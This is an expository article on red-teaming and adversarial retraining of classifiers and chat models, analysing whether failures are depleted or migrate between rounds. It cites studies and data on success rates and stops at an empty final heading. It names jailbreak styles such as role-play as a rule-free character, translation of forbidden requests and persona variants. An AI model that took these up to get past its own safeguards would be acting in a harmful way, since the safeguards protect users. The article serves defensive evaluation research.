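# Failure migration when models are retrained on the failures people find

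## How people attack a model and the model is retrained

In human adversarial testing, people deliberately look for a machine-learning model's faults by writing inputs on which they expect it to fail. The developers add the failures to the training data, retrain the model, and let people attack the new version. Researchers have done this with systems that detect hate speech, answer questions about a text, or chat with the public. Names for the practice include "dynamic adversarial data collection" and "build it, break it, fix it"; with chat models it is usually called red-teaming. Developers repeat the process, hoping that each version will have fewer faults than the last, but it is hard to tell whether it does because they see only the failures that somebody found.

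Much of the early work concerned classifiers, which are models that sort each input into one of a fixed set of categories, such as "offensive" and "safe". A classifier learns from training data, which consists of examples with the right answers attached. Researchers hold back other examples, the test data, to measure how well it handles inputs it has not learned from. Fine-tuning means further training a model that has already learned from a large body of general text, using a smaller set of examples for one particular job. The input distribution is the mix of inputs that a model receives from some source, including how common each kind is. Comments under a newspaper's articles have a very different distribution from messages written to get past the newspaper's filter, so a classifier can do well on the comments and badly on those messages.

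### One round, step by step

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, for example, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to detect offensive language. They fine-tuned BERT, a general-purpose language model, on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about a tenth of them offensive. This classifier was their first target model. A target model is the version that people attack in a given round, and a round is one cycle of attacking a model, checking the results and retraining on them.

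The attackers were crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Each saw instructions to write a message that they believed was "not ok" but that the system would mark as "ok". A message counted as "ok" if one could send it "in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". Half the time, the instructions also included a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, to keep the messages varied.

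Suppose a worker submits an insult that contains a swear word, and the classifier marks it as not ok. The worker sees the verdict and has one more try. An obvious next move is to keep the insult and drop the swear word. Among the messages, Dinan and colleagues found the phrase "snakes hiding in the grass", which has no offensive word in it, so a reader has to understand the whole phrase to see the insult. If the classifier marks such a message as ok, the worker earns a point. Workers had two tries for each point so that they could learn from the first verdict where the model was weak. They could earn five points in a sitting, though the points were worth no money.

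When a message gets past the classifier, the classifier may have been right and the worker wrong. Here, a "break" therefore means an input that other people have confirmed as valid and on which the model does what it should not. Dinan and colleagues had two workers review each safe message in their data, but they describe no such check of each offensive one. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) were stricter in *Learning from the Worst*. They hired and trained twenty annotators to attack a hate-speech classifier over four rounds. From the second round on, three to five other annotators reviewed each newly written message that had fooled the model. If two or more of them thought the label was wrong or the message unrealistic, an expert decided.

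Even this check has limits, because the checkers sometimes disagreed. Vidgen and colleagues measured the checkers' agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha fell from 0.815 in the second round to 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth. Over the same rounds, the share of hateful messages that were implicit or subtle rose from 15% to 29%, and people tend to disagree more about such messages. Some of the later breaks are probably partly disputes about what counts as hate.

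Dinan and colleagues collected 1,000 offensive messages in each round. A classifier could score perfectly on those alone by calling everything offensive, so they added nine safe messages from ordinary small talk for every offensive one. They set aside a fifth of the combined messages for tuning and testing, and trained the next version on the rest, along with the messages from all earlier rounds and the original Wikipedia comments.

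The old data stay in the training set because a model can lose old skills as it learns new ones. Vidgen and colleagues also trained classifiers on a single round's messages, and some of these did well on certain rounds' test messages and far worse on others. Their original data had nearly 469,000 entries and the first round added only about 11,000, too few to have much influence on training. After testing different ratios on held-out data, they included the first-round messages five times and the second-round messages a hundred times.

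As a further precaution, they took about half of each round's test messages from annotators whose writing appeared nowhere in the training data. In the second round they had noticed that the model did much worse on messages from people whose writing it had not been trained on, so part of its apparent skill came from recognising the habits of a few writers.

When the new version is ready, it becomes the target model and the attackers start again.

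### Why people do the attacking

Programs can also attack models. A well-established method for images is to compute a change to the pixels that is too small for a viewer to notice but flips the classifier's answer. This method suits text badly. As Dinan and colleagues point out, a small change to a sentence can change its meaning a great deal, and then the right answer may have changed along with the model's. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a film review in which "I love this movie" becomes "I'm mad for this movie". The new sentence is still praise, though a simple system may take "mad" for a complaint. Changing "for" to "at" makes it a complaint. A program that swaps words needs some way to detect this difference, which a person sees at once.

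People can also write attacks from scratch, drawing on irony, knowledge of the world and what was said earlier in the conversation. In a later part of their study, Dinan and colleagues showed workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply. One speaker had said that they cooked occasionally but loved to read more, and a worker replied that reading the menu didn't count. Nothing in that reply is offensive by itself, and no small edit to an existing insult would produce it.

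Ettinger and colleagues report a contest that allows a rough comparison of handmade and machine-made attacks. Four teams tried to break systems that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. A team's score was the percentage of its test cases that broke a system, weighted by how accurate the system normally was and averaged over all the systems. The two teams whose members chose their changes by hand, with linguistics in mind, scored 31.17 and 28.66. The two that generated their changes by machine scored 19.28 and 7.48, and they still needed people to remove the nonsense. This evidence is thin because there were only four teams, and against one of the systems the better machine-made set did as well as the handmade ones. The generators also date from 2017. Language models now write fluent text, and Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce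 Harms*, point to work in which one language model attacks another.

So the argument that only people can write good attacks has weakened. The argument that people are needed for their judgement has held up better, since somebody has to decide whether a joke about a group is hateful, or whether an answer to an awkward question does harm. Ganguli and colleagues let their attackers decide what counted as "harmful" instead of defining it for them. However, *YourBench* (2025), which presents a system for generating test questions automatically, describes human collection of this kind as expensive and slow to scale.

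### From a contest in 2017 to chat models

The 2017 contest was modeled on Build It Break It Fix It, a computer security competition in which some teams wrote programs and others looked for security holes. In the language version, "builders" made the systems. "Breakers" saw the systems' answers on sample sentences, then wrote pairs of nearly identical sentences, hoping that a system would get one right and the other wrong. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to test systems on inputs that ordinary training neglects. Training optimizes a model's average performance over its input distribution, so a model can do well overall even if it mishandles a rare construction. Their example of such a construction is negation.

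The contest ended with the scores, and nobody repaired the systems. The organisers also found some of the breakers' labels questionable and recommended that outsiders check them next time. Dinan and colleagues later added a repair stage and replaced the research teams with crowdworkers. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues ran three rounds on the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. Two people checked each break, and a third settled disagreements. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later applied the same loop of attack and repair to a classifier for descriptions of injury in fiction.

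In September 2020 Facebook, now Meta, opened Dynabench, a website for this kind of attack and retraining. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) describes the site as bringing together "model hackers", who look for inputs that models get wrong, and "model builders", who try to make models that get fewer wrong. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues explain in *Dynabench* (2021) that a visitor writes an example in a web browser, sees the model's prediction almost at once, and can add a note on why the model went wrong. Other people verify the examples that fooled it. Once newer models handle most of what fooled the older ones, the researchers in charge of a task can make the newer models the targets and begin another round. The site opened with four tasks: deciding whether one statement follows from another, answering questions about a passage, judging the sentiment of a text, and detecting hate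 speech. The hate speech data came from the four rounds run by Vidgen and colleagues.

*Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) let anyone set up a task on Dynabench by writing a short configuration file. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs benchmarks for the machine-learning industry, announced that it would develop the platform further and reported that more than 1,800 users had contributed more than 500,000 examples. Dynabench is no longer used only for attacking models. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the challenge, a competition to train language models on modest amounts of text, used Dynabench only to host its leaderboards.

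A chat model is harder to score than a classifier because its answers are free text and there is no list of correct ones. A red team is a group of people that a developer asks to attack its system to find harms before others do. A jailbreak is an input that gets a chat model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse.

Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, give one of the fullest early accounts of such an exercise. They recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks in the form of open-ended conversations. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies from the model and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a second model, called a preference model, to score replies for harmlessness. They then trained the chat model by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for replies that the preference model scored well, and let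 the workers attack the result. The failures therefore reached the chat model indirectly, through the data used to train the preference model. Workers rated their own success from 0 to 4 at the end of each conversation, which is a looser standard than having other people confirm that an attack worked. Ganguli and colleagues credit the earlier build, break and fix projects for the approach.

People keep attacking a model after its release. Ettinger and colleagues warned in 2017 that users would try to break any released language system for fun. This had already happened to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that its developers shut down after users attacked it. Developers of chat models now use red teams before a release, and afterward they can collect the jailbreaks that users discover and share. They can add both the red teams' findings and the users' jailbreaks to the next version's training data.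 But these come from different attacker pools, meaning the people who attack in a given round, with their skills, tools and incentives. For example, a crowdworker who has a few minutes per conversation will find different failures from a hobbyist who has a free weekend.

### Will the failures run out?

Kiela and colleagues expect the annotators' attacks to get any model biases "fixed in the limit", provided that developers keep testing against the earlier rounds as well as the latest. On this view, a model has a stock of faults and each round removes some of them, so the attackers have fewer and fewer to find.

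In its launch announcement, Meta AI instead predicts that when training has made a model robust to one weakness, the annotators "can then go in search of other weaknesses", and it promises that the process "cannot saturate". If attackers can always find something, the limit in which everything is fixed is too far off to be of much use. Neither the idea of that limit nor the announcement's claim rests on a measurement, and both come from people explaining what they hoped the platform would do. The rival expectation, which follows the announcement, is that people find whatever is easiest to find with their current methods, and that when training removes those failures they try other methods and find other failures, perhaps nearly as many as before. Kiela and colleagues mention a worse possibility, in which annotators concentrate on one weakness, the improved model forgets what it learned in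 earlier rounds, and the "progress" is cyclical.

For many products it hardly matters whether failures run out or turn up elsewhere. If a comment filter used to miss one insult in a hundred and now misses one in a thousand, readers are better off, and a moderator can delete the rest. Kiela and colleagues built their platform around attacks because, they argue, the worst case deserves more attention than the average in a critical system. A chat model that could explain how to make a weapon is such a system. One working jailbreak is enough, since the person who finds it can post it for others to copy. Each further round of attacks brings real protection if failures run out, and the developer then has some reason to relax when attackers find nothing. But if failures turn up elsewhere, finding nothing shows only that those attackers did not reach the next failure in the time they had.

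## Three things that can happen to failures after retraining

After a developer retrains a model, the easiest thing to measure is how often the next attackers succeed. That rate can change because the model's failures changed or because the attackers looked in different places. To separate these two causes, one can start by defining a model's failures independently of anyone's search for them.

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) defines a classifier's error set as all the inputs it gets wrong. A chat model has no list of right answers, but we can define its failure set, F, similarly as every input on which it does something it should not. F includes inputs that nobody has typed, so nobody can write it out in full.

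The attackers' search distribution, A, gives the probability that an attacker's attempt is a particular input. The deployment distribution, D, gives the probability that a message from real use is that input. The two can differ. For example, attackers might spend most of their time on role-play, asking the model to speak as a character who has no rules, while ordinary users hardly ever do this.

If the checkers confirm every real failure, the discovery rate per attempt is A(F), the probability that an attempt falls in the failure set F. The deployment failure probability is D(F), the probability that a message from real use falls in F. Worst-case reliability is how the model behaves on the worst input that someone could find and send, however rare that input is.

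Discovery, deployment failures and worst-case reliability can each change while the other two stay the same. If attackers read about a trick online and all start using it, discovery rises even though the model and its ordinary users haven't changed. If a company launches the model in a country whose language it handles badly, deployment failures rise, and attackers may never notice. Shirali and colleagues similarly point out that a classifier with 95% accuracy can still do badly if real inputs are concentrated in the 5% it gets wrong. If retraining turns the model's most dangerous answer from full instructions into a vague outline that still counts as a failure, only worst-case reliability improves. Ozment and Schechter describe a similar case in *Milk or Wine* (2006). The developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, added protections that made security holes less damaging without removing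 them, so a count of holes doesn't show the improvement.

Software engineers call D the operational profile. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of older software in which about a third of the bugs would take 5,000 years of ordinary use to appear. A tester could find many of these bugs, but fixing them would improve almost nothing for users. The paper's method leaves out deliberate attackers because their behaviour is hard to predict with a distribution. For the same reason, A can describe what attackers did in a past round but is a poor guide to what they will do next.

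### Depletion, displacement and created failures

Retraining replaces the old version's failure set with a new one. Some inputs drop out because the new version handles them correctly, and others stay because the new version still fails on them. The new set can also include created failures, which are inputs that the old version handled correctly but the new version does not.

Depletion means that retraining removes failures faster than it adds them, so that fewer remain. Since a language model can fail on endlessly many inputs, "fewer" needs a yardstick. If one weights failures by how often they come up in real use, the sum is:

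D(new F) = D(old F) − D(removed failures) + D(created failures)

Depletion occurs when the removed failures outweigh the created ones under D. The result can differ if failures are weighted by a fixed search distribution instead. For example, retraining might remove a failure that users often ran into and create one that only attackers would look for.

Displacement means that attackers move to failures that existed before the retraining but nobody had found. It has no term in the sum because it doesn't change the set of failures. Depletion and displacement can therefore happen together, and probably often do. "Failure migration" covers both displacement and created failures, though in displacement only the attackers move.

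### Running new breaks on the old version

Displaced and created failures look the same to an attacker because, in both cases, an attack works now and nobody has a record of it working before. The developer can tell them apart by saving a copy of the earlier version and running each new attack on it. If the attack also works on the saved copy, the failure is old; otherwise, retraining created it. Old failures call for a wider search, while created ones call for a change in how the developer retrains.

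In research on model updates, the standard term for an example that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong is a negative flip, and the reverse is a positive flip (*Positive-Congruent Training*, 2020). That paper's negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of all test examples. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by only the number of examples that the old version got right, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The measure closest to the saved-version test is "negative flip impact", which *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) defines as the share of the new version's errors that are negative flips. If the new version makes 100 errors and the old version got 30 of those examples right, the impact is 30%.

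These measures use a fixed set of test examples, while the saved-version test uses whatever the attackers found, so its result also reflects their habits. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) comes closer to this test by extending negative flips to robustness. The test is worth running because *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that the usual method, retraining on old and new data together, leads to a high negative flip rate.

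Nie and colleagues scored each version on the breaks from every round, which provides a rough saved-version test. The target model from round one got 28.9% of the round-two breaks right, and the target from round two got 22.0% of the round-three breaks right. Guessing among the three labels would give 33%. The earlier versions also failed on most of the new breaks, so most of those failures existed before retraining.

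The remaining 29% and 22% should not be counted as created. In the later rounds, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of the target in the same way from different random starting points, and picked one at random for each turn. A break that worked on one copy did not always work on another. A model trained in the same way as the round-three target got 20.4% of the round-three breaks right, and the version before it got only slightly more, 22.0%. If retraining had created many of these failures, the older version should have done clearly better. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers switched to a stronger kind of model after round one and added news, fiction and other new sources of text in round three.

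OpenAI ran a similar comparison with a program as the attacker. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) replayed attacks from the program's training on several versions of GPT-5. The attacks succeeded more often on earlier versions than on later ones, by a factor of up to nearly two. This would be expected if later training removed more of these failures than it created, though an average can hide some of the failures it created.

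Whether a failure counts as old or new also depends on which earlier version the developer saved. From their second round on, Dinan and colleagues accepted a message only if it fooled both the original classifier and the latest one, so every later failure was old compared with the original. But the classifier from the first retraining caught some round-three messages, all of which had fooled the original and the classifier from the second retraining. The second retraining had therefore brought back failures that the first had fixed, and a developer who saved only the original would have missed this.

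Chance also complicates this, because a chat model can give different answers to the same message. *No Universal Signal* avoids the problem by making the models' answers reproducible. A developer who can't do this should run each break several times on both versions and compare how often each version fails.

### Role-play and translation

Suppose attackers spend 80% of their attempts on role-play and 20% on translation (putting a forbidden request into another language). Each attack style succeeds in 10% of attempts, so the discovery rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 10% = 10%. In real use, role-play makes up 1% of messages and translation 0.1%. Both styles still succeed 10% of the time, and no other messages cause failures. The deployment failure probability is therefore 1% × 10% + 0.1% × 10% = 0.11%.

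The developer then retrains the model in a way that closes role-play completely and leaves translation as it was.

| Situation | Discovery rate | Deployment failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 10% | 0.11% |
| After the fix, with attempts divided as before | 2% | 0.01% |
| After the fix, with all attempts on translation | 10% | 0.01% |

If the developer measures the discovery rate before the attackers adapt, it has fallen by four fifths. A month later it is back at 10%, and the fix seems to have achieved nothing. Neither measurement reflects the change for users, who now meet 100 failures per million messages, down from 1,100. If translation can still produce the model's worst answer, worst-case reliability is the same in all three rows.

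Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, offer a general way to separate these effects. They study models that change the data they later receive, such as a traffic forecast that sends drivers onto a road it predicted would be empty. They split the new model's error into its error on the old mix of inputs and the change in error caused by the shift to a new mix. In the attack example, the new version's discovery rate is 2% on the attackers' old mix, and their move to translation adds 8 percentage points.

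Real users can switch methods too. If everyone who used role-play switches to translation, translation becomes 1.1% of real use and the deployment failure probability returns to 0.11%. The improvement for users therefore lasts only if most of them were not trying to get around the model's rules, or if those who were don't bother to find another way.

The translation breaks also work when the developer runs them on the saved version, so this is displacement. Suppose instead that translation never worked before the fix and succeeds 10% of the time afterwards. Discovery rises from 8% to 10%, and the saved version passes on every translation break, so retraining created them. Deployment failures still fall, from 0.10% to 0.01%, because role-play is ten times as common as translation in real use. A developer might accept that trade, but would want to know what in the training made translation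 start working.

### Cases that are hard to classify

Fixes are often incomplete. Suppose the new training examples all feature film villains, and the model still fails when the character is somebody's grandmother. Role-play was one failure region, meaning a set of similar inputs on which the model fails for the same reason, and the fix has covered only part of it. Fewer inputs now fail but the number of regions is the same, so this counts as depletion only if we count inputs. The grandmother prompts also break the saved version, so these failures existed before retraining, and attackers changed their prompts only slightly to find them.

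Ordinary software has the same problem. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes in 682 open-source projects. Of these fixes, 7% failed to close the security hole completely and nearly 5% harmed the software in some way. Partial fixes are probably more common in language models, because nobody can see where a model's failure region ends, whereas those programmers could read the faulty code.

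A partial fix can also make the saved-version test give the wrong result. Attackers adjust their wording until the new version fails, and that exact wording may not work on the saved version even though a slightly different one would. The developer would then record the failure as created by retraining, although the saved version already had it. Running several rewordings of each successful attack on the saved version reduces this risk.

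Another difficulty is a break that somebody knew about but never reported. An attacker who knows that translation works may keep quiet while role-play is easier, then use translation the day after the fix. The saved-version test correctly shows that the failure is old. But the developer cannot know what people kept to themselves, so for displacement, "not found" has to mean "not in the developer's records". The discovery rate is also misleading, because the attacker did the searching before anyone started counting. In software, a security hole can likewise circulate among a few attackers before the vendor hears of it, a stage that Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) calls "private exploitation".

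Sometimes a failure remains but the current attacker pool can no longer trigger it. The only attackers who spoke a certain language may have left, or the failure may now take more attempts than the rules allow. Nie and colleagues let writers make up to five tries per item in the first round and ten in later rounds. A failure that takes fifteen tries would not appear in their results, although someone outside the study could keep trying. In both cases the failure set hasn't changed, so there is no depletion even if the discovery rate falls to zero. Worst-case reliability hasn't changed either, because it depends on what anyone could find.

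### The "whack-a-mole" argument

In the arcade game, a player hits a mole with a mallet and another comes up from a different hole. People who doubt the value of attack and retraining often compare it to this game. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. After each retraining, people find new breaks.
2. So the failures are not running out.
3. So retraining is futile.

The first step is an observation about whether people find breaks, and anyone can check it if other people confirm the breaks. But a count of breaks alone shows little about how hard they were to find. Dinan and colleagues collected a fixed 1,000 messages a round, so the count would have been the same whether the task was getting easier or harder.

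Getting from there to the second step requires knowing how much effort the attackers made, how skilled they were and where they looked. Nie and colleagues say that a lower error rate means a better model only if the annotators' quality and the difficulty of the texts stay constant. The model can also change without a lasting change in the discovery rate. In the role-play example, the rate returns to 10% even though a whole attack style has gone.

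Rescorla made a careful version of the argument for security holes in ordinary software. He looked at how quickly people found holes in several operating systems and could not rule out that the rate was constant over long periods, which is weaker than showing that it was constant. He also assumed that fixes never introduce new holes, which favours the people who find and publish holes.

Ozment and Schechter answered with 7.5 years of data on OpenBSD. They traced 140 security holes to the version that introduced each one, much as the saved-version test dates a break, and found that 87 of them (62%) were there at the start. The rate at which people reported these older holes fell slowly, and half of them took at least 2.6 years to be reported. Ozment and Schechter warn that nobody recorded how many people were looking, for how long, or how skilled they were. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does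 OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the web browser Firefox, and concluded that both had become less vulnerable. So, at least in software, people can keep finding failures steadily while the number left slowly falls.

How much each fix matters also depends on how many failures there are. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) takes up the security writer Bruce Schneier's question of whether vulnerabilities are "dense or sparse". Removing one vulnerability makes a real difference if there are six, but not if there are six thousand. Geer suggests that a constant flow of fixes might mean flaws are dense, but that inference again depends on search effort staying constant. It also treats flaws as interchangeable, although one round of retraining may fix a whole region of a model's failures or only its failures on a few sentences.

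Retraining can be worthwhile even if the failures never run out. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that any modern software in use always has more undiscovered vulnerabilities, yet it quotes Schneier's view that practices which remove many of the easy ones "greatly improve software security". An attacker who has to look harder may give up, and users may meet far fewer failures, as they do in the role-play example. To show that retraining is futile, someone would have to show that the removed failures were rare in real use and that the remaining ones are just as easy to find and just as harmful. The first condition can hold, as it does for the 5,000-year bugs. If attackers mostly find inputs that no user would send, retraining on them does little for users, whether or not the failures run out.

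When a vendor publishes a fix, attackers learn about the hole and use it on computers whose owners have not updated. In Rescorla's model, publishing is therefore worthwhile only if p × (C₁ + C₂) > C₂, where p is the chance that criminals would otherwise find the hole themselves, C₁ is the damage they would do in secret and C₂ is the damage after publication. C₂ is small for a chat model that runs on its developer's servers, since one update reaches everybody at once, but it can be large for a model that people have downloaded to their own machines.

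Wallace and colleagues report a case in which the first step of the argument holds but the second looks doubtful. During training, their attacking program moved to new approaches whenever the model under attack learned to resist the old ones. In a separate exercise, on scenarios held out of training, the program's success rate fell from one model version to the next and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. The decline is encouraging, but it may partly reflect GPT-5.6's training on attacks from the same program. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that the program does not consider.

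The argument is most persuasive for systems in which one jailbreak is enough, since fixing 99 of 100 doesn't improve worst-case reliability if someone can still find the last one. Retraining is still useful if finding it now takes a specialist several months rather than a beginner an afternoon. Checking this requires measuring effort, which a list of jailbreaks doesn't show.

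## How often people fooled the model in successive rounds

Between 2019 and early 2021, three research teams each repeatedly attacked and retrained a model, and published how often the attackers succeeded in each round. Dinan and colleagues studied offensive messages, Vidgen and colleagues studied hate speech, and Nie and colleagues studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another.

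In the inference task, a writer was given a short passage and one of three labels, and had to write a statement that fit the label. The labels were definitely correct given the passage, definitely incorrect, and neither. The attack worked if the model chose a different label. One passage described the film *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film of the same name. A writer in 2019 claimed that *Toolbox Murders* was both 41 and 15 years old. This is correct because there are two films, but the model labelled it incorrect. After each try, the writer saw the probability the model gave each label, which helped them plan the next try.

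### Success rates by round

| Round | Offensive messages that got past the classifier | Inference statements confirmed as breaks | Hate-speech entries that fooled the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3% | 18.33% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 31.1% | 8.07% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 18.3% | 8.60% | 27.8% |
| 4 | – | – | 27.7% |

The figures are comparable within a column but not across a row, because the teams counted differently. Dinan and colleagues counted every message that got past the model, without checking that it was offensive. Vidgen and colleagues counted every entry in their data, including harmless ones, using the labels that stood after review. Only the inference column gives a strict fooling rate, the share of submitted inputs that other people confirmed had fooled the model.

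Before checking, Nie and colleagues' models seemed to fail on 29.68%, 16.59% and 17.47% of the statements in rounds one, two and three. The checkers confirmed 62% of these apparent failures in round one, but just under half in rounds two and three.

In every column the largest drop comes between the first two rounds, but only the hate-speech rate clearly levels off after that. The inference rate rises slightly in round three, but that round included new kinds of passages. On Wikipedia passages, the only kind that appeared in all three rounds, the rate fell again, to 6.92%. The inference writers also needed more tries, with an average of 3.4 in round one and 6.4 in each of the next two, or 7.4 for the Wikipedia part of round three. The offensive-message rate was still falling steeply when the third round ended, and the workers' average score had dropped from 4.56 points out of five to 2.56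 and then 1.6.

When Dinan and colleagues then had workers reply to part of a conversation, the average score rose back to 2.89, even though the classifier had by then also been trained on round three. It had never been trained to take the other speaker's words into account. The size of the rebound is uncertain, because the paper also reports that 76.8% of messages in this stage got past the classifier. At that rate, a worker with two tries per point should average about 4.7 points. The same calculation roughly matches the reported score for each of the first three rounds, so one of the two figures for the conversation stage is probably wrong or counts something different.

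### How the attacks changed

For comparison, Dinan and colleagues asked other workers to write offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier. Of these ordinary messages, 18.2% contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 2.6%, 1.5% and 1.2% of the attacks in the three rounds. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the ordinary messages and in 5.8%, 5.5% and 9.8% of the attacks. The researchers also labelled 100 ordinary messages and 100 round-one attacks by hand. The attacks more often used figurative language (19% against 11%) and more often required knowledge of the world (14% against 8%), such as knowing that many cultures find eating cats offensive.

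Most of the swearing had already disappeared in round one, before any retraining, because the original classifier was good at catching it. So the biggest change in style came from people trying to fool a classifier, rather than from retraining it. Retraining seems to have added a smaller shift toward negation, though the only evidence for this is a word count.

Nie and colleagues sorted 500 breaks from each round by the reasoning they required. Numbers, mostly dates and ages, contributed to 38% of the breaks in round one and 32% in round two. In round three the share was only 10% according to the paper's table, or 17% according to its text. Breaks that depend on word meanings, such as synonyms and opposites, became more common. The shift may reflect displacement, with writers giving up on numbers once the model had learned to handle them, but it may also reflect a change in the passages.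 Numbers appeared in 73% of the round-two passages and only 42% of the round-three ones. Wikipedia articles often open with dates, and writers are less likely to test the model on someone's age when the passage has no dates.

In the hate-speech rounds, some kinds of hate remained much harder to catch than others. Vidgen and colleagues recorded the type of hate from round two on. The classifier missed 18.4% of threats in round two and 18.3% in round four. For animosity, their term for implicit or subtle abuse, the figures were 40.1% and 44.5%. None of the five types improved by more than five percentage points. The drop in the overall rate after round two, from 34.3% to 27.7%, must therefore have come mainly from harmless entries that the classifier no longer flagged. (The paper's text and table disagree about how errors divide between hateful and harmless entries, but the rates by type fit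 the table.)

### Testing each version on every round's attacks

From round two on, Dinan and colleagues ran every message through both the original classifier and the latest one during collection, so they could compare the two on the same attacks. The original missed 74.3% of messages in round one, about 76% in round two and about 83% in round three. The workers' messages had not become easier to catch, so the fall from 74.3% to 18.3% reflects a change in the classifier.

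Part of that change came from the new versions flagging more messages. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, 85% of the comments flagged by the original classifier were offensive, compared with 71% for the final version. The share of offensive comments it caught rose from 82% to 86%. Workers earned points only for offensive messages that got through, so nobody was looking for harmless messages the new versions flagged.

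Nie and colleagues trained BERT on different combinations of data and tested it on the breaks from each round. These are the percentages it got right:

| Training data | Round 1 breaks | Round 2 breaks | Round 3 breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference data only | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| Plus all three rounds | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 |

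The target model from round one, shown in the first row, scored zero on the round-one test set because that set contains only statements it got wrong. The later targets used RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT. They scored above zero on their own rounds (19.3% and 20.4%) only because each was a set of copies with slightly different weaknesses. Guessing would have given 33%. These scores don't measure a model's quality, because even an excellent model would fail a test made up of its own mistakes.

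In the last column, training on the first two rounds raised BERT's score on round three from 28.8% to 33.4%, about the score expected from guessing. Adding round three's data raised it to 46.1%. This suggests that each round's data helps mainly with attacks from the same round and does little against the next round's.

However, the round-three test set understates how useful the earlier rounds were. Its writers were trying to fool a RoBERTa model already trained on data from rounds one and two. Statements that the model had learned to handle from that data were unlikely to fool it and enter the test set. BERT was trained on the same data and probably learned to handle many of the same statements. The test set therefore leaves out most of the failures that the first two rounds fixed, so we can't use it to estimate how many there were.

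A higher score does not always mean better inference. Nie and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa model that saw only the statements, not the passages. With data from all three rounds, it scored 46.3% on round two and 42.8% on round three, barely less than the 48.9% and 44.4% of the version that saw both. Without the passages, the model could not check whether the statements followed from them, so it must have learned how writers tend to phrase each kind of statement. Nie and colleagues take the narrow gap as a sign that the tests are difficult. It also suggests that some of BERT's jump to 46.1% came from learning the writers' habits.

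Vidgen and colleagues built their test sets from all the entries in a round, including those the target classified correctly, so a target's score on its own round is not close to zero. They report macro F1, which combines missed hate and false alarms into a score out of 100 and gives the hateful and harmless classes equal weight. On the round-four test, the four successive versions scored 60.91, 60.87, 74.83 and 75.97. Almost all the improvement came with the third version, the first trained on data from round two.

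The second version was no better than the first on that test, and it was worse on the round-three test (62.89 against 66.07). This is weak evidence that retraining created a failure. The second version beat the first by about eight points on both development sets, which are separate samples from the same rounds. Each test set had only about 1,000 entries, and half of them came from a handful of annotators whose work was not in the training data. The style of those few annotators could easily have changed the result.

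### An outside test for hate speech

To avoid depending on their own attackers, Vidgen and colleagues also tested the four versions on HateCheck, a collection of 3,728 short messages. Röttger, Vidgen and others wrote the messages after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people who work for non-governmental organisations. The collection covers 18 ways of expressing hate and 11 kinds of harmless message that a classifier might mistake for hate. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first version to 95% for the fourth, compared with 77% for the best of four earlier systems.

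The first version was less accurate than a classifier that called every message hateful would have been, since 69% of the messages are hateful. The second version came closer to calling everything hateful. It caught 91% of the hateful messages but classified only 67% of the harmless ones correctly, fewer than the first version did. The fourth version caught 95% of the hateful messages and classified 93% of the harmless ones correctly.

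This is the best evidence from the three projects that retraining made failures rarer, because nobody chose the HateCheck messages by seeing which ones fooled a particular version of the model. But the test was not fully independent, because HateCheck tests many of the weaknesses that Vidgen and colleagues told their annotators to exploit in round two, such as deliberate misspellings and harmless messages that quote hate in order to condemn it. After removing capitals and punctuation, the researchers found only 21 matches between their data and HateCheck, but a classifier can also benefit from training on the same kinds of message in different words. They add that a good result shows that a classifier lacks particular weaknesses, without proving that it is strong in general.

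HateCheck remains difficult for some general-purpose language models. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5 on it without training them for the task. Their error rates were 94%, 77% and 85% on harmless messages that quote hate to oppose it. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the idea to Southeast Asian languages. Google's Gemini was right on 93% of implicit insults in Tamil, OpenAI's o3 on 79% and DeepSeek's model on 29%. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) notes that HateCheck and the data from the four rounds are now part of HateModerate, a larger benchmark.

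### The inference breaks and later models

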